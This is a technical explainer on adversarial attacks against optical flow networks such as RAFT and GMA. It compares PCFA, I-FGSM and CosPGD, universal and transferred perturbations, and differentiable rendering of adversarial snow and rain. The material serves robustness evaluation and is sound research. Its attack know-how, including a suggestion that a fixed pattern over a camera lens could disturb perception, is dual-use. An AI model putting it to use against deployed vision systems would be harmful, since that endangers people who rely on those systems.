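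A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, has zero slope at the bound, so the optimizer can always lower the total objective by going slightly outside it. The usual remedy is to solve a series of problems with increasing penalty weights, which Schmalfuss and colleagues rejected because it takes too much computation. The exact penalty has a kink at the bound, which can be a problem for optimizers that assume a smooth function, but they report that it worked well in practice. Their implementation compares the squared norm with the squared bound because the norm itself has no usable derivative at δ = 0, where the attack begins.

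A projection guarantees that the final perturbation stays within the bound, but a penalty only discourages violations, so the final norm is worth computing and reporting. If it is slightly too large, a tester can scale the perturbation down and run the network again.

PCFA minimizes the penalized loss with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, but a good step length also depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Storing the curvature exactly would take a matrix with 2.8 million rows and as many columns, so L-BFGS estimates it from how the gradient changed over the last few steps. L-BFGS also uses the size of each derivative, which the sign methods discard. This suits an L2 bound, because the attacker can make larger changes to color values that affect the flow by making smaller changes to those that hardly affect it. PCFA takes 20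 L-BFGS steps per frame pair.

### Keeping the colors valid

Adding a perturbation can push a color value below 0 or above 1. The simplest remedy is to clip it, as earlier flow attacks did. Schmalfuss and colleagues also tried a change of variables that Carlini and Wagner had introduced in an attack on classifiers. The optimizer works on an unrestricted number *w* for each color value and computes the perturbation from it:

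$$\delta_z=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_z)+1\big)-\mathcal{I}_z$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbed value $\mathcal{I}_z+\delta_z$ always lies between 0 and 1. The same change in *w* changes this value less when it is closer to either limit. For example, raising *w* by 0.1 takes a mid-gray value of 0.5 (*w* = 0) to about 0.55, but takes a bright value of 0.9 (*w* ≈ 1.10) only to about 0.917.

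With clipping, once a value has left the valid range, small changes to its perturbation no longer affect the clipped frame, so the loss provides no gradient to move the value back. The tanh version avoids this problem inside the range, but pure black and pure white correspond to infinite *w*, so the implementation has to start those values slightly inside the range, where they barely move. The change of variables is also unsuitable for a single perturbation added to both frames, because the same *w* would give a different perturbation in each frame.

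### Which loss works

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested both ways of keeping colors valid with three losses: AEE, mean squared error (MSE), and cosine similarity. MSE averages the squared lengths of the same differences that AEE uses. They attacked RAFT on frames from the KITTI test set with a bound of 0.005. A more effective attack has a lower attack strength value and a higher robustness score.

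| Loss | Colors kept valid by | Attack strength, zero target | Robustness score, zero target | Robustness score, negated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEE | Clipping | 3.76 | 29.12 | 44.11 |
| AEE | tanh | 3.54 | 29.31 | 47.99 |
| MSE | Clipping | 10.51 | 22.96 | 29.09 |
| MSE | tanh | 7.46 | 25.88 | 31.94 |
| Cosine similarity | Clipping | 32.37 | 0.00 | 81.35 |
| Cosine similarity | tanh | 32.37 | 0.00 | 40.19 |

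With the AEE loss and a zero target, tanh brings the flow 6% closer to the target than clipping does, and the robustness score hardly changes. The gain is larger with the MSE loss (29%) and with the AEE loss and a negated target, where attack strength improves from 22.48 to 18.84. Someone who only wants a zero-target robustness score could use either method.

The choice of loss matters more. Replacing AEE with MSE roughly doubles or triples the remaining distance to zero flow. The MSE gradient is proportional to the distance between a pixel's predicted flow and the target, so an error of 60 pixels contributes 60 times as much as an error of one pixel, whereas the two contribute equally under AEE. Much of the MSE attack therefore goes toward changing the flow in the fastest-moving parts of the image. AEE also has an advantage in this comparison because it is the measure of success. The penalty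 weights differed too (500,000 for AEE and 5 million for MSE with a zero target), so the loss alone may not explain the gap.

AEE's derivative is undefined at any pixel where the attacked flow exactly matches the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues rarely encountered this problem because a tight bound prevents an exact match.

With a zero target, cosine similarity left the flow at its initial distance of 32.37. The formula shows why:

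$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\varphi_i,\qquad \cos\varphi_i=\frac{\check f_i\cdot f^t_i}{\|\check f_i\|\,\|f^t_i\|}$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the attacked vector and the target vector at pixel *i*. When $f^t_i=0$ at every pixel, every term is 0/0. Software commonly adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid an error, which makes each term 0 whatever the network predicts. The loss is then constant and its gradient is zero, which would explain why the perturbations never left their starting point.

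Replacing the zero target with very short vectors would not help. To erase motion, an attacker has to shorten the predicted vectors, but cosine similarity does not depend on their length, so its gradient can only turn them. The loss does not control length with the negated target either, and even the less extreme tanh run ended farther from the target (86.00) than it began (64.74).

### Is PCFA's lead over I-FGSM a fair result?

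Schmalfuss and colleagues compared PCFA with I-FGSM on FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net, RAFT and GMA, using KITTI test frames, a zero target and all five bounds. PCFA brought the flow closer to zero than I-FGSM did for every network and bound. At a bound of 0.05, PCFA erased the visible motion.

At equal ε, however, PCFA's L2 limit allows every perturbation that I-FGSM's L-infinity limit does, and many more. Schmalfuss and colleagues reduced the imbalance by measuring the L2 norm of each I-FGSM perturbation and plotting its result at that norm. This accounts for I-FGSM perturbations having a smaller L2 norm than PCFA's limit permits, but the comparison still favors PCFA because the L-infinity limit keeps I-FGSM from concentrating its changes on sensitive pixels. To find out which optimizer is better, a tester would also need to apply I-FGSM's L-infinity limit to PCFA.

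The attacks also used different amounts of computation. Schmalfuss and colleagues count ten backward passes per L-BFGS step, or 200 per frame pair for PCFA. I-FGSM needs one pass per step and ran for 10 to 25 steps, so PCFA used 8 to 20 times as many passes. They acknowledge that PCFA needs more computation and attribute this to its more complex constrained optimization.

Agnihotri and colleagues report that 40 steps of PGD on RAFT, run on a single V100 graphics card, took 37 minutes for KITTI and 9.3 hours for the clean and final passes of Sintel, including data loading and saving. If each backward pass took the same time, 200 backward passes would take about 3 hours for KITTI and 44 hours for Sintel.

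With as many passes as PCFA, I-FGSM would probably close only part of the gap. In the tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, PGD's distance to zero flow on KITTI fell from 10.5 pixels after 10 steps to 7.3 after 40, so a ten-step run is clearly too short. But most of that improvement came by step 20, and even after 40 steps PGD was about twice as far from the target as PCFA had been in the RAFT experiment above, even though PGD's bound of 0.031 allowed a root-mean-square change six times PCFA's. The checkpoints and frames were different, so this comparison only suggests that more steps alone wouldn't be enough.

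PCFA's lead is thus good evidence that it measures robustness better, because it gets closer to the worst case. The lead is weaker evidence that L-BFGS optimizes better than signed steps, since the norm, the stopping rule and the number of passes also changed.

### CosPGD: weighting the pixels

PGD adds up the losses of all pixels and follows the gradient of the sum. It can therefore keep gaining at pixels that respond easily while others stay as they were. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by a weight that depends on how well the prediction already matches the target. In a targeted attack, it minimizes

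$$\sum_i\Big(1-\cos\big(\psi(\check f_i),\,\psi(f^t_i)\big)\Big)\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss at pixel *i* and ψ is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight is small where prediction and target agree, so the attack concentrates on pixels that still disagree. An untargeted attack uses the cosine itself as the weight, with the ground truth in place of the target, and so concentrates on pixels that are still correct.

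Agnihotri and colleagues designed the weighting with segmentation in mind, where the network outputs a score for each class and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For optical flow, they apply softmax to the two components of the flow vector, which are not class scores. This does avoid the 0/0 problem, because the zero vector becomes (0.5, 0.5) and has a well-defined direction. But the softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference, with odd consequences for a zero target:

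| Predicted vector | Distance to zero flow | After softmax | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.09 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.26 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.29 |
| (10, 10) | 14.1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |

The weight barely rises beyond a difference of 3 pixels, so CosPGD treats pixels with moderate and fast motion almost alike. A pixel moving diagonally by (10, 10) gets a weight of zero, as if it had already reached the target, although it is the farthest of the four. Few pixels have exactly equal components, and changes made for neighboring pixels may affect those that do. Still, the weight is only a loose measure of closeness to the target.

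It nevertheless helps. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked RAFT with a zero target on KITTI and obtained these averages, in pixels:

| Steps | PGD, distance to target | CosPGD, distance to target | PGD, robustness score | CosPGD, robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
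| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 25.0 | 27.4 |

CosPGD gets closer to the target in 20 steps than PGD does in 40, and its weighting adds almost no time. On KITTI, 40 steps took 38 minutes with CosPGD and 37 with PGD. On Sintel's final pass, the distance to the target after 40 steps was 1.3 pixels for CosPGD and 2.6 for PGD. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend CosPGD partly because it works within few steps. Their segmentation results support this, but for flow the two attacks give practically identical results up to the fifth step.

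In untargeted attacks, which only have to move the flow away from the truth, CosPGD and PGD caused about equal average errors on KITTI, but CosPGD produced a lower percentage of outliers. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that CosPGD spreads moderate damage over more pixels, while PGD causes drastic damage at a few. But equal averages with fewer outliers could also mean that CosPGD caused larger errors at fewer pixels, and the two summary figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

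They also compared CosPGD with PCFA under the same L2 bound on RAFT, PWC-Net, GMA and SpyNet, using zero and negated targets and 20 steps each. They say the two performed similarly. If each CosPGD step took one backward pass, CosPGD matched PCFA with about a tenth of the computation. That would also suggest that much of PCFA's lead over I-FGSM comes from the L2 bound and the longer search, and less from L-BFGS.

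### Two PGD results can describe different tests

"Robust to PGD" says little until the tester also specifies which frames the attacker could change, by how much, toward what goal and with how many steps. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, evaluated a defense for several vision tasks, including optical flow with RAFT. The defense shifts the input by a few pixels in various directions, computes features for each shifted copy, moves the features back into alignment and averages them. Their attack on flow differs from the PCFA comparison in almost every setting:

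| Setting | PCFA | I-FGSM, as compared with PCFA | PGD in the defense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames changed | Both | Both | First only |
| Limit | L2, 0.005 | L-infinity, 0.005 | L-infinity, 10/256 ≈ 0.039 |
| Largest root-mean-square change over both frames, in levels | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Goal | Zero flow | Zero flow | As far as possible from the reference flow |
| Backward passes | 200 | 10–25 | 10 |
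| Data | KITTI 2015 | KITTI 2015 | DAVIS |

PCFA and I-FGSM also ran at the other four bounds. The step size in the defense test is a quarter of the bound, so a color value can reach the limit in four steps, with six steps remaining.

This attacker may change each value in the first frame by about 10 levels, which is generous, but it can't change the second frame and gets a twentieth as many backward passes as PCFA. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so you can't infer a PCFA score from the PGD result, or the reverse. Lao and colleagues report that their defense recovers up to 29.2% of the accuracy that RAFT loses under attack. If an attack raised the error from 1 pixel to 11, a 29.2% recovery would lower it to about 8. The figure applies to their attacks, and the defense might recover more or less against a longer search over both frames.

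Where ground truth is missing, Lao and colleagues use the clean prediction as the reference flow, a common choice. Before the first step, the attacked prediction is identical to the clean one, so the distance between them is zero and its derivative is undefined. An attack meant to increase this distance therefore has to start from a slightly perturbed frame, as PGD does with its random start. A targeted attack doesn't have this problem unless the clean flow already matches the target.

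An attacker who knows about a defense can adapt by computing gradients through it. Lao and colleagues ran such adaptive attacks on image classifiers but not on flow networks. For an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, the defense raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attacker differentiated through every shifted copy, accuracy fell to 52.39%, which removed about a third of the gain. The benefit for optical flow might shrink in the same way, so the reported 29.2% is best treated as optimistic.

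The adaptive attack raised memory use from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for a single 224 × 224 pixel image. Lao and colleagues count this as an advantage of the defense, and it may be one for a deployed system. But it is only an inconvenience when measuring robustness, because the memory needed to find a bad perturbation doesn't limit the damage that perturbation does. A tester can also save memory by processing the shifted copies one at a time and adding up their gradients.

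### Checking that an attack was strong enough

The most direct check is to take more steps. In the KITTI results above, a tester who stopped PGD after 10 steps would report a score of 22.1 for RAFT, although CosPGD reaches 27.4 in 40 steps under the same bound. Plotting the score against the number of steps shows whether it has leveled off, but a plateau can be a limit of the attack method, since PGD's curve had almost leveled off at 25.0, well below CosPGD's score.

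Stopping an attack too early can reverse a robustness ranking. Agnihotri and colleagues found this when they attacked segmentation networks with SegPGD. After three steps, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3, with a segmentation score of 9.19% against 6.76%. After ten steps, PSPNet scored lower, at 2.72% against 3.84%. The same could happen with two flow networks if one takes more steps to attack.

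The search for a perturbation can fail for a particular combination of loss and target, as it does for cosine similarity with a zero target. The tester should therefore try several combinations and keep the largest robustness score for each frame pair before averaging. Suppose attack A scores 30 and 5 pixels on two pairs, and attack B scores 10 and 25. Each attack averages 17.5, but the per-pair maxima average 27.5, which is a better estimate of the worst case. Lao and colleagues do the equivalent for classifiers, reporting accuracy under the worst of several attacks on each image.

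Running the attack at several bounds can reveal optimizer failures that a single bound can't. Any perturbation allowed at 0.005 is also allowed at 0.01, so the true worst case can't become milder as the bound grows. If the measured attack gets weaker at a larger bound, the optimizer has missed a perturbation it found at the tighter one. At a bound of 0.1, Schmalfuss and colleagues could bring the output of every network they tested close to the chosen target. If an attack fails at that bound, the cause is probably a faulty gradient or an unsuitable step size rather than a robust network.

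The same reasoning applies whenever one set of allowed perturbations contains another. Schmalfuss and colleagues compared separate perturbations for the two frames with a single perturbation added to both, using clipping, a zero target and a bound of 0.005. A shared perturbation is a special case of a separate pair, so the best separate pair must do at least as well. On RAFT, the separate perturbations got closer to the target, leaving a distance of 3.76 pixels against 5.35 for the shared one. On PWC-Net, the shared perturbation got closer, at 3.82 against 4.28. If both runs respected the same bound per color value, the search for separate perturbations cannot have found the optimum for PWC-Net, even with 20 L-BFGS steps.

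Repeating a run shows how much the scores vary. Schmalfuss and colleagues list a robustness score of 27.75 for RAFT on KITTI with their published code, but 29.31 in their supplement for the same bound and target. This 5% difference between two releases of the same test suggests that a gap of about a pixel between networks is weak evidence that one is more robust.

For a recurrent network such as RAFT, the attacker also needs to check that the gradient passes through the whole sequence of corrections to the flow estimate. Each correction determines where the next one looks for matches, but code written for training can treat the running estimate as a constant at each correction, which cuts the gradient there. An attacker who reuses this code gets a gradient that covers the last correction but misses much of the influence of the earlier ones. If the early corrections add up to 30 pixels and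 the last one contributes 0.1, most of the motion the attacker wants to erase lies outside the direct path of the gradient. The attack might then have little effect even on a fragile network.

To test for this, a tester can shift the frames a tiny distance forward and backward along a random direction and compare the measured change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. Measuring the change takes two forward passes. The two changes should agree closely when the network runs as many corrections as in the final evaluation. If they don't, the gradient has to be fixed before the robustness score is meaningful.

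## One perturbation for many images and other networks

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every frame pair, using the weights of the network under test. A universal perturbation is one pattern optimized over many frame pairs and added to all of them. The idea comes from image classification. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed such a pattern for the classifier VGG-19, and it also changed the labels of more than 53% of images on every other architecture they tested. Universal patterns are much weaker against flow networks, but researchers disagree about whether that means the networks are robust.

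### Four kinds of pattern

Because a flow network takes two frames, the attacker can either optimize a separate pattern for each frame or add one shared pattern to both. Schmalfuss and colleagues call these disjoint and joint perturbations. Either kind can be frame-specific or universal, and each combination answers a different question:

| | Separate patterns | One shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
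| Frame-specific | How far can any change within the bound move the flow for this pair? | How far can an overlay that stays fixed between the frames move the flow for this pair? |
| Universal | Do two fixed patterns exist that disturb the network in most scenes? | Could one fixed pattern, such as a mark on the lens, disturb it in most scenes? |

A worst-case test needs separate, frame-specific patterns, because the other three kinds are special cases of them. The attack by Lao and colleagues, which leaves the second frame unchanged, is also a special case. In a running video, however, each frame is the second frame of one pair and the first frame of the next, so it would need two different patterns at once. Only someone who can edit the pairs inside the system could add both. A shared universal pattern avoids this problem and is the closest of the four to something an attacker could mount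 in front of a camera.

Schmalfuss and colleagues ran all four versions of PCFA on the KITTI test frames, with a zero target and a bound of 0.005. The remaining distances to zero flow, in pixels, were:

| Pattern | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-specific, separate | 3.22 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| Frame-specific, shared | 4.16 | 5.84 | 3.82 | 5.35 | 4.78 |
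| Universal, separate | 22.03 | 14.57 | 19.13 | 28.88 | 28.49 |
| Universal, shared | 20.49 | 14.19 | 18.99 | 28.53 | 27.17 |

RAFT's clean flow averages 32.37 pixels, so separate frame-specific patterns remove 88% of the motion and separate universal patterns only 11%. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized the universal patterns on the same frames they used to measure them, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain this gap. A single pattern has much less effect than one tailored to each pair, at least with this optimizer.

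SpyNet's universal result of 14.19 appears to be the best because SpyNet predicts shorter motion even on unperturbed images. Universal patterns change its output by only about 2 pixels on KITTI, so its clean flow can average at most about 16 pixels, roughly half of RAFT's.

### Why a shared pattern wins only when it is universal

The shared universal pattern gets closer to the target than separate universal patterns do on all five networks. This is odd, since a shared pattern is a special case of separate ones. When the patterns are frame-specific, separate ones do better on every network except PWC-Net.

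Schmalfuss and colleagues considered whether the zero target might explain the shared universal pattern's advantage, since a pattern at the same place in both frames resembles a motionless object and could help produce zero flow. They repeated the experiment with the negated flow as the target, and the shared pattern again performed better, with a distance of 60.15 pixels against 61.04 on RAFT. They took this as a sign that the choice of target doesn't matter.

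That test doesn't settle the question, because a pattern that shortens the flow also brings it closer to the negated target. If a vector shrinks from (10, 0) to (8, 0), its distance to zero falls from 10 to 8, and its distance to (−10, 0) falls from 20 to 18. Motionless structures could therefore help with both targets. A fast, uniform motion would be a better target, since a motionless pattern should hinder the attack in most scenes.

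They suggest overfitting to batches as a possible explanation instead. The optimizer takes one L-BFGS step on each batch of four frame pairs and goes through the dataset 25 times. Separate patterns have twice as many values to adjust and may fit the peculiarities of each batch. A shared pattern has to work on both frames, so the optimization already requires some generalization.

The training and evaluation frames were the same, so this can't be overfitting in the usual sense, where a pattern works on the training images and fails on new ones. If batches are the cause, each step probably undoes some of what earlier steps achieved on other frames. The shared pattern's lead would then reflect a poor search for separate patterns rather than a limit on how well they can work. A tester could check this by starting the separate search from the finished shared pattern. Any further improvement would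 show that the original search had not found the best separate patterns.

### Patterns trained on one network and tested on another

In their transfer experiment, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized one universal pattern for each network on the KITTI training frames, then added it to the test frames given to all five networks. In the table below, each column corresponds to the network used to train the pattern, and each row to the network tested. Each entry is a robustness score in pixels.

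| KITTI: tested network | SpyNet's pattern | FlowNet2's pattern | PWC-Net's pattern | GMA's pattern | RAFT's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.69 | 3.29 | 2.22 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| PWC-Net | 2.19 | 1.53 | 2.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| GMA | 2.14 | 3.12 | 2.97 | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| RAFT | 1.87 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

Each column of the table shows how well one network's pattern transfers, and each row shows how easily one network is disturbed. SpyNet's pattern changes the flow estimates of all five networks by 1.87 to 2.69 pixels. RAFT's pattern changes those of RAFT and GMA by 3.52 and 3.95 pixels, but those of the other three by at most 1.17. The other networks' patterns barely affect SpyNet. Swapping rows and columns would wrongly suggest that RAFT's pattern works on every network and SpyNet's only on SpyNet.

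Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared the patterns visually. They suggest that networks whose patterns transfer to other networks rely mainly on robust image features that generalize well, whereas the fine-scaled patterns for RAFT and GMA affect only those two. This is plausible, but the similarity between RAFT and GMA may matter as much. GMA keeps RAFT's recurrent scheme, so a pattern that works against one would very likely work against the other.

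They repeated the experiment on Sintel's final pass, again training on the training frames and scoring on the test frames:

| Sintel: tested network | SpyNet's pattern | FlowNet2's pattern | PWC-Net's pattern | GMA's pattern | RAFT's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 2.05 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| FlowNet2 | 2.54 | 3.11 | 2.47 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| PWC-Net | 2.25 | 2.28 | 3.38 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
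| GMA | 5.72 | 6.77 | 5.79 | 7.22 | 7.28 |
| RAFT | 6.79 | 7.78 | 6.86 | 8.18 | 8.44 |

On Sintel, every pattern shifts the output of RAFT and GMA by at least 5.72 pixels, while no pattern shifts that of any other network by more than 3.38 pixels. The pattern optimized for SpyNet shifts RAFT's output more than three times as far as SpyNet's own. Sintel has about five times as many training frames as KITTI has training pairs, so the Sintel patterns went through more optimization steps. The extra steps alone can't explain the difference between the datasets, because the scores of FlowNet2, SpyNet and PWC-Net under their own patterns barely changed. The averages don't show whether RAFT and GMA fail moderately on most Sintel frames or badly on a few.

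A ranking based on transferred patterns depends on where the patterns came from. RAFT is the most robust of the five networks against SpyNet's pattern on KITTI, but the least robust against SpyNet's pattern on Sintel. When each network is tested with its own KITTI pattern, SpyNet is the most robust and GMA the least.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared these patterns with universal patches 102 pixels across. The patches changed the five networks' predicted flow by 0.76 to 1.38 pixels, while PCFA's patterns changed it by 2.25 to 3.81. PCFA's effect was 1.6 times that of the patches for SpyNet, the smallest ratio, and 4.6 times for RAFT, the largest. SpyNet's ratio is hard to interpret because it is uncertain how strongly the patches change the colors.

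### Are flow networks robust to universal attacks?

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, by Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, reaches a more reassuring conclusion, although its frame-specific attacks succeeded easily. At an L-infinity bound of 0.02, I-FGSM brought the flow closer to an unrelated target than to the true motion. On ten randomly chosen KITTI pairs, it moved the flow toward the target at all four bounds tested, down to 0.002.

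They reduced the damage from untargeted attacks by fine-tuning the networks on attacked frames. They say this had little negative effect on accuracy, except for their modified FlowNetC. For RAFT, that is fair at a bound of 0.002, where the error on clean frames rose from 5.47 to 5.96 pixels, but at 0.02 the error nearly doubled to 10.15. Fine-tuning at 0.002 also gave little protection against attacks at 0.02.

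Universal patterns severely reduced accuracy only at large bounds. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox infer that a perturbation reduces accuracy in combination with the particular images it was made for. They consider flow networks robust as long as attackers cannot access the image stream.

The two universal experiments differ in several ways:

| Setting | Schrodi, Saikia and Brox | Schmalfuss and colleagues, transfer tests |
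|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Separate | Shared |
| Bound | L-infinity, 0.02 to 0.5 | L2, 0.005 |
| Largest root-mean-square change, in levels of 255 | 5.1 to 127.5 | 1.3 |
| Search | I-FGSM, five steps of 0.002 | One L-BFGS step per batch, 25 passes |
| Loss | L2 loss | AEE to zero flow |
| Score | Error against ground truth | Distance from clean prediction |
| Networks | Modified FlowNetC, PWC-Net, RAFT | FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net, RAFT, GMA |
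| Data | KITTI | KITTI and Sintel |

On KITTI, the results are largely compatible. RAFT's own universal pattern moves the network's output by 3.52 pixels, so it can't raise the error by more than that. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox plot their errors on an axis that runs to 125 pixels, where an increase of 3.5 would hardly show. Whether such an increase is severe is a matter of judgment. It is small next to the 29 pixels of a frame-specific attack, but it would be 60% of RAFT's clean error in their patch tests, which was 5.86 pixels.

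Their smallest bound permits about four times the root-mean-square change that PCFA's does, which makes the mild damage they found more notable. However, PCFA can concentrate its changes on sensitive pixels, and its search may be better. Sintel is a bigger problem for their conclusion, because a shift of 8.44 pixels from changes of about one color level is hard to reconcile with a general claim of robustness. Their universal test didn't include Sintel.

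Stereo matching experiments give another reason for caution. Like optical-flow networks, stereo networks match points between two images, but the images come from side-by-side cameras and the displacement, called disparity, is horizontal. In *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) optimized a universal pair of 64 × 64 pixel tiles and repeated them across the two images. At an L-infinity bound of 0.02, the share of wrong disparities on KITTI 2015 rose from 1.47% to 48.43% for the network AANet and from 4.25% to 87.72% for PSMNet. The pattern optimized for AANet also raised PSMNet's error to 61.66%.

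This is the smallest bound at which Schrodi, Saikia and Brox tested universal patterns on flow networks, and the damage was mild. Flow networks may be harder to disturb, or the tiles may be a better attack. When Berger and colleagues applied their KITTI patterns to a rendered dataset, AANet's error rate was 46.14% with the tiles and 36.09% with full-size patterns, although a repeated tile is a special case of a full-size pattern. As with the shared flow patterns, the more restricted pattern did more damage. Running the tiled attack on RAFT would help decide between these explanations.

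The two teams report similar weak spots. Berger and colleagues found that 72.96% of disparities were wrong in the sky but only 16.82% on cars, and they suspect that uniform regions offer too few clues for matching. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox found that universal patterns do more damage in dark, uniform areas such as shadows, and in scenes where the camera moves fast. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this.

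Their condition about the image stream also needs qualifying, because an attacker must read the stream to tailor a pattern to each image pair, but not to add a fixed one. Berger and colleagues suggest that someone could optimize a universal pattern on an off-the-shelf network and place it over a lens as a filter. A digital result doesn't show that this would work, because a printed filter would have to remain effective despite blur and changing light.

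### What a black-box result says about the worst case

A transferred pattern that moves the flow proves that the tested network is at least that fragile under the same bound. It also shows that an attacker can do this damage without the network's weights. A pattern that fails to transfer proves much less, as RAFT's scores on KITTI at a bound of 0.005 show:

| Attack on RAFT | Robustness score |
|---|---|
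| SpyNet's universal pattern | 1.87 |
| RAFT's universal pattern | 3.52 |
| Separate patterns for each frame pair | 29.31 |

A tester who had only SpyNet's weights would report less than a fifteenth of the 29.31 shift that PCFA finds with access to RAFT. Even that larger shift is a lower bound, so even a very small black-box score cannot certify that a network is robust.

How well a pattern transfers to other networks also depends on how the attacker made it. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* reports much better transfer when the attack penalizes changes to the flow of objects outside the target. The tested networks were the same with and without the penalty, so the difference came from the attack. Frame-specific patterns can transfer too. In *Stereopagnosia* (2020), Wong, Mundhra and Soatto found that perturbations optimized on one stereo network also disturbed others, though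 less strongly.

Transferred patterns are useful even when the tester has the network's weights. On KITTI, RAFT's pattern changed GMA's predicted flow by 3.95 pixels, while GMA's own pattern changed it by 3.81. The difference is small, but it means the search on GMA missed a stronger universal pattern. Testing each network with every available pattern takes only forward passes, and the tester can start a new search from the most damaging one.

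## Rendering and optimizing adversarial snow, rain and fog

Adversarial weather has no norm bound, but it has to look real. Thousands of white snowflakes alter the frames far more than PCFA's changes of one or two color levels. The attack needs a renderer that produces believable weather and lets an optimizer compute gradients through it.

### Why single-image weather is not enough

Suppose an attack paints optimized snow onto a single photograph. If a tester added the same snow to both frames of a pair, the flakes would stay in place like dirt on the lens. Painting new snow on each frame instead would leave the flakes in the first frame with no counterparts in the second. Neither version shows falling snow, so a network that fails on either one might still handle real snow.

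In real snowfall, a flake's position in the second frame depends on its position in the first, its fall and the camera's motion. Fog also has to be consistent between frames, so a bank between two houses has to stay between them as the camera pans.

In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss and colleagues compared eight earlier weather attacks on tasks such as image classification, object detection and steering. None kept the weather consistent between frames, and only one, a haze attack, accounted for the scene's 3D geometry. Several conventional renderers of rain, snow and fog did both, but they weren't differentiable, so an attacker couldn't use gradients to adjust the particles.

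For tasks that involve only one image, the older approach still makes sense. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, optimizes procedurally generated fog to attack classifiers of remote-sensing images. Some flow tests also lack full consistency. In the snow corruption of *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), the two frames contain different particles that share only a direction of motion. This tests how a network handles clutter that has no match in the other frame, rather than how it tracks falling flakes.

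In 2023, Schmalfuss and colleagues ruled out generative models because these could not keep weather consistent in space and time. That objection is weaker now that the system in *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can turn sunny driving videos into bad-weather ones, with tire splashes and moving windshield wipers, while preserving the road texture and traffic layout. With an explicit particle model, though, the tester still knows where every flake is and can move it. In *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2022) pointed out that one could even compute the true flow of a snowy scene this way, but a year later they noted that the true flow is ambiguous where particles are blurred and semi-transparent.

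The 2022 work introduced the renderer and the attack, but only for snow. The attack optimized the flakes' positions and transparency, and the team tested it on GMA, FlowNet2 and SpyNet. For *Distracting Downpour*, the same team added motion blur, adjustable colors and a second way of blending particles into the image, which let them render rain, sparks and fog as well. They also extended the tests to six networks.

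### From a point in space to pixels

To create a snowflake, Schmalfuss and colleagues sample a point $p_1$ uniformly from the part of the scene that is visible in at least one of the frames. Their program draws points from a 3D box and rejects those that appear in neither frame, which can take a long time in large scenes. They also give the flake a 3D motion vector *m*, which points straight down for snow.

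To draw each flake, the program picks a small grayscale picture, or template, from a library and rotates it by a random angle. It makes the template smaller at greater depths and sets an opacity θ that also depends on depth. (The published name for θ is "transparency", but a higher value makes the flake more visible.) In the code, opacity peaks at a depth of 2 scene units, so very near and very distant flakes are fainter. Finally, the program blurs the template with a disk-shaped filter to imitate an out-of-focus lens.

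Rain and sparks also have motion blur. The program replaces each particle with *K* copies, spaced evenly along its 3D motion, and divides the opacity by *K*. For rain, *K* is 20 and the copies cover 15% of the motion between frames. A drop that falls 0.2 units between frames therefore leaves a streak 0.03 units long. At a depth of 2 units, this streak would be 15 pixels long for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Because the copies lie in 3D space, the streaks change with the camera's viewpoint and motion, an effect that a blur filter applied to the image would not reproduce.

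The next step finds the flake's position in each image:

$$p_1^I=P\big(p_1+\delta_{p_1}\big),\qquad p_2^I=P\big(T_{\mathrm{rel}}(p_1+\delta_{p_1})+(m+\delta_{p_2})\big)$$

*P* projects a 3D point onto the image. With camera poses $T_1$ and $T_2$, $T_{\mathrm{rel}}=T_2T_1^{-1}$ converts a position relative to the first camera into one relative to the second. The offsets $\delta_{p_1}$ and $\delta_{p_2}$ are zero until the attack begins.

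Suppose a flake starts at the center of the first image, at a depth of 2, and falls 0.2 units while the camera slides 0.1 units to the right. The flake is then 0.1 units left of the camera's center and 0.2 below it. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 50 pixels left of the center of the second image and 100 pixels below it. At a depth of 10, the same motion would shift the flake only 10 pixels left and 20 down.

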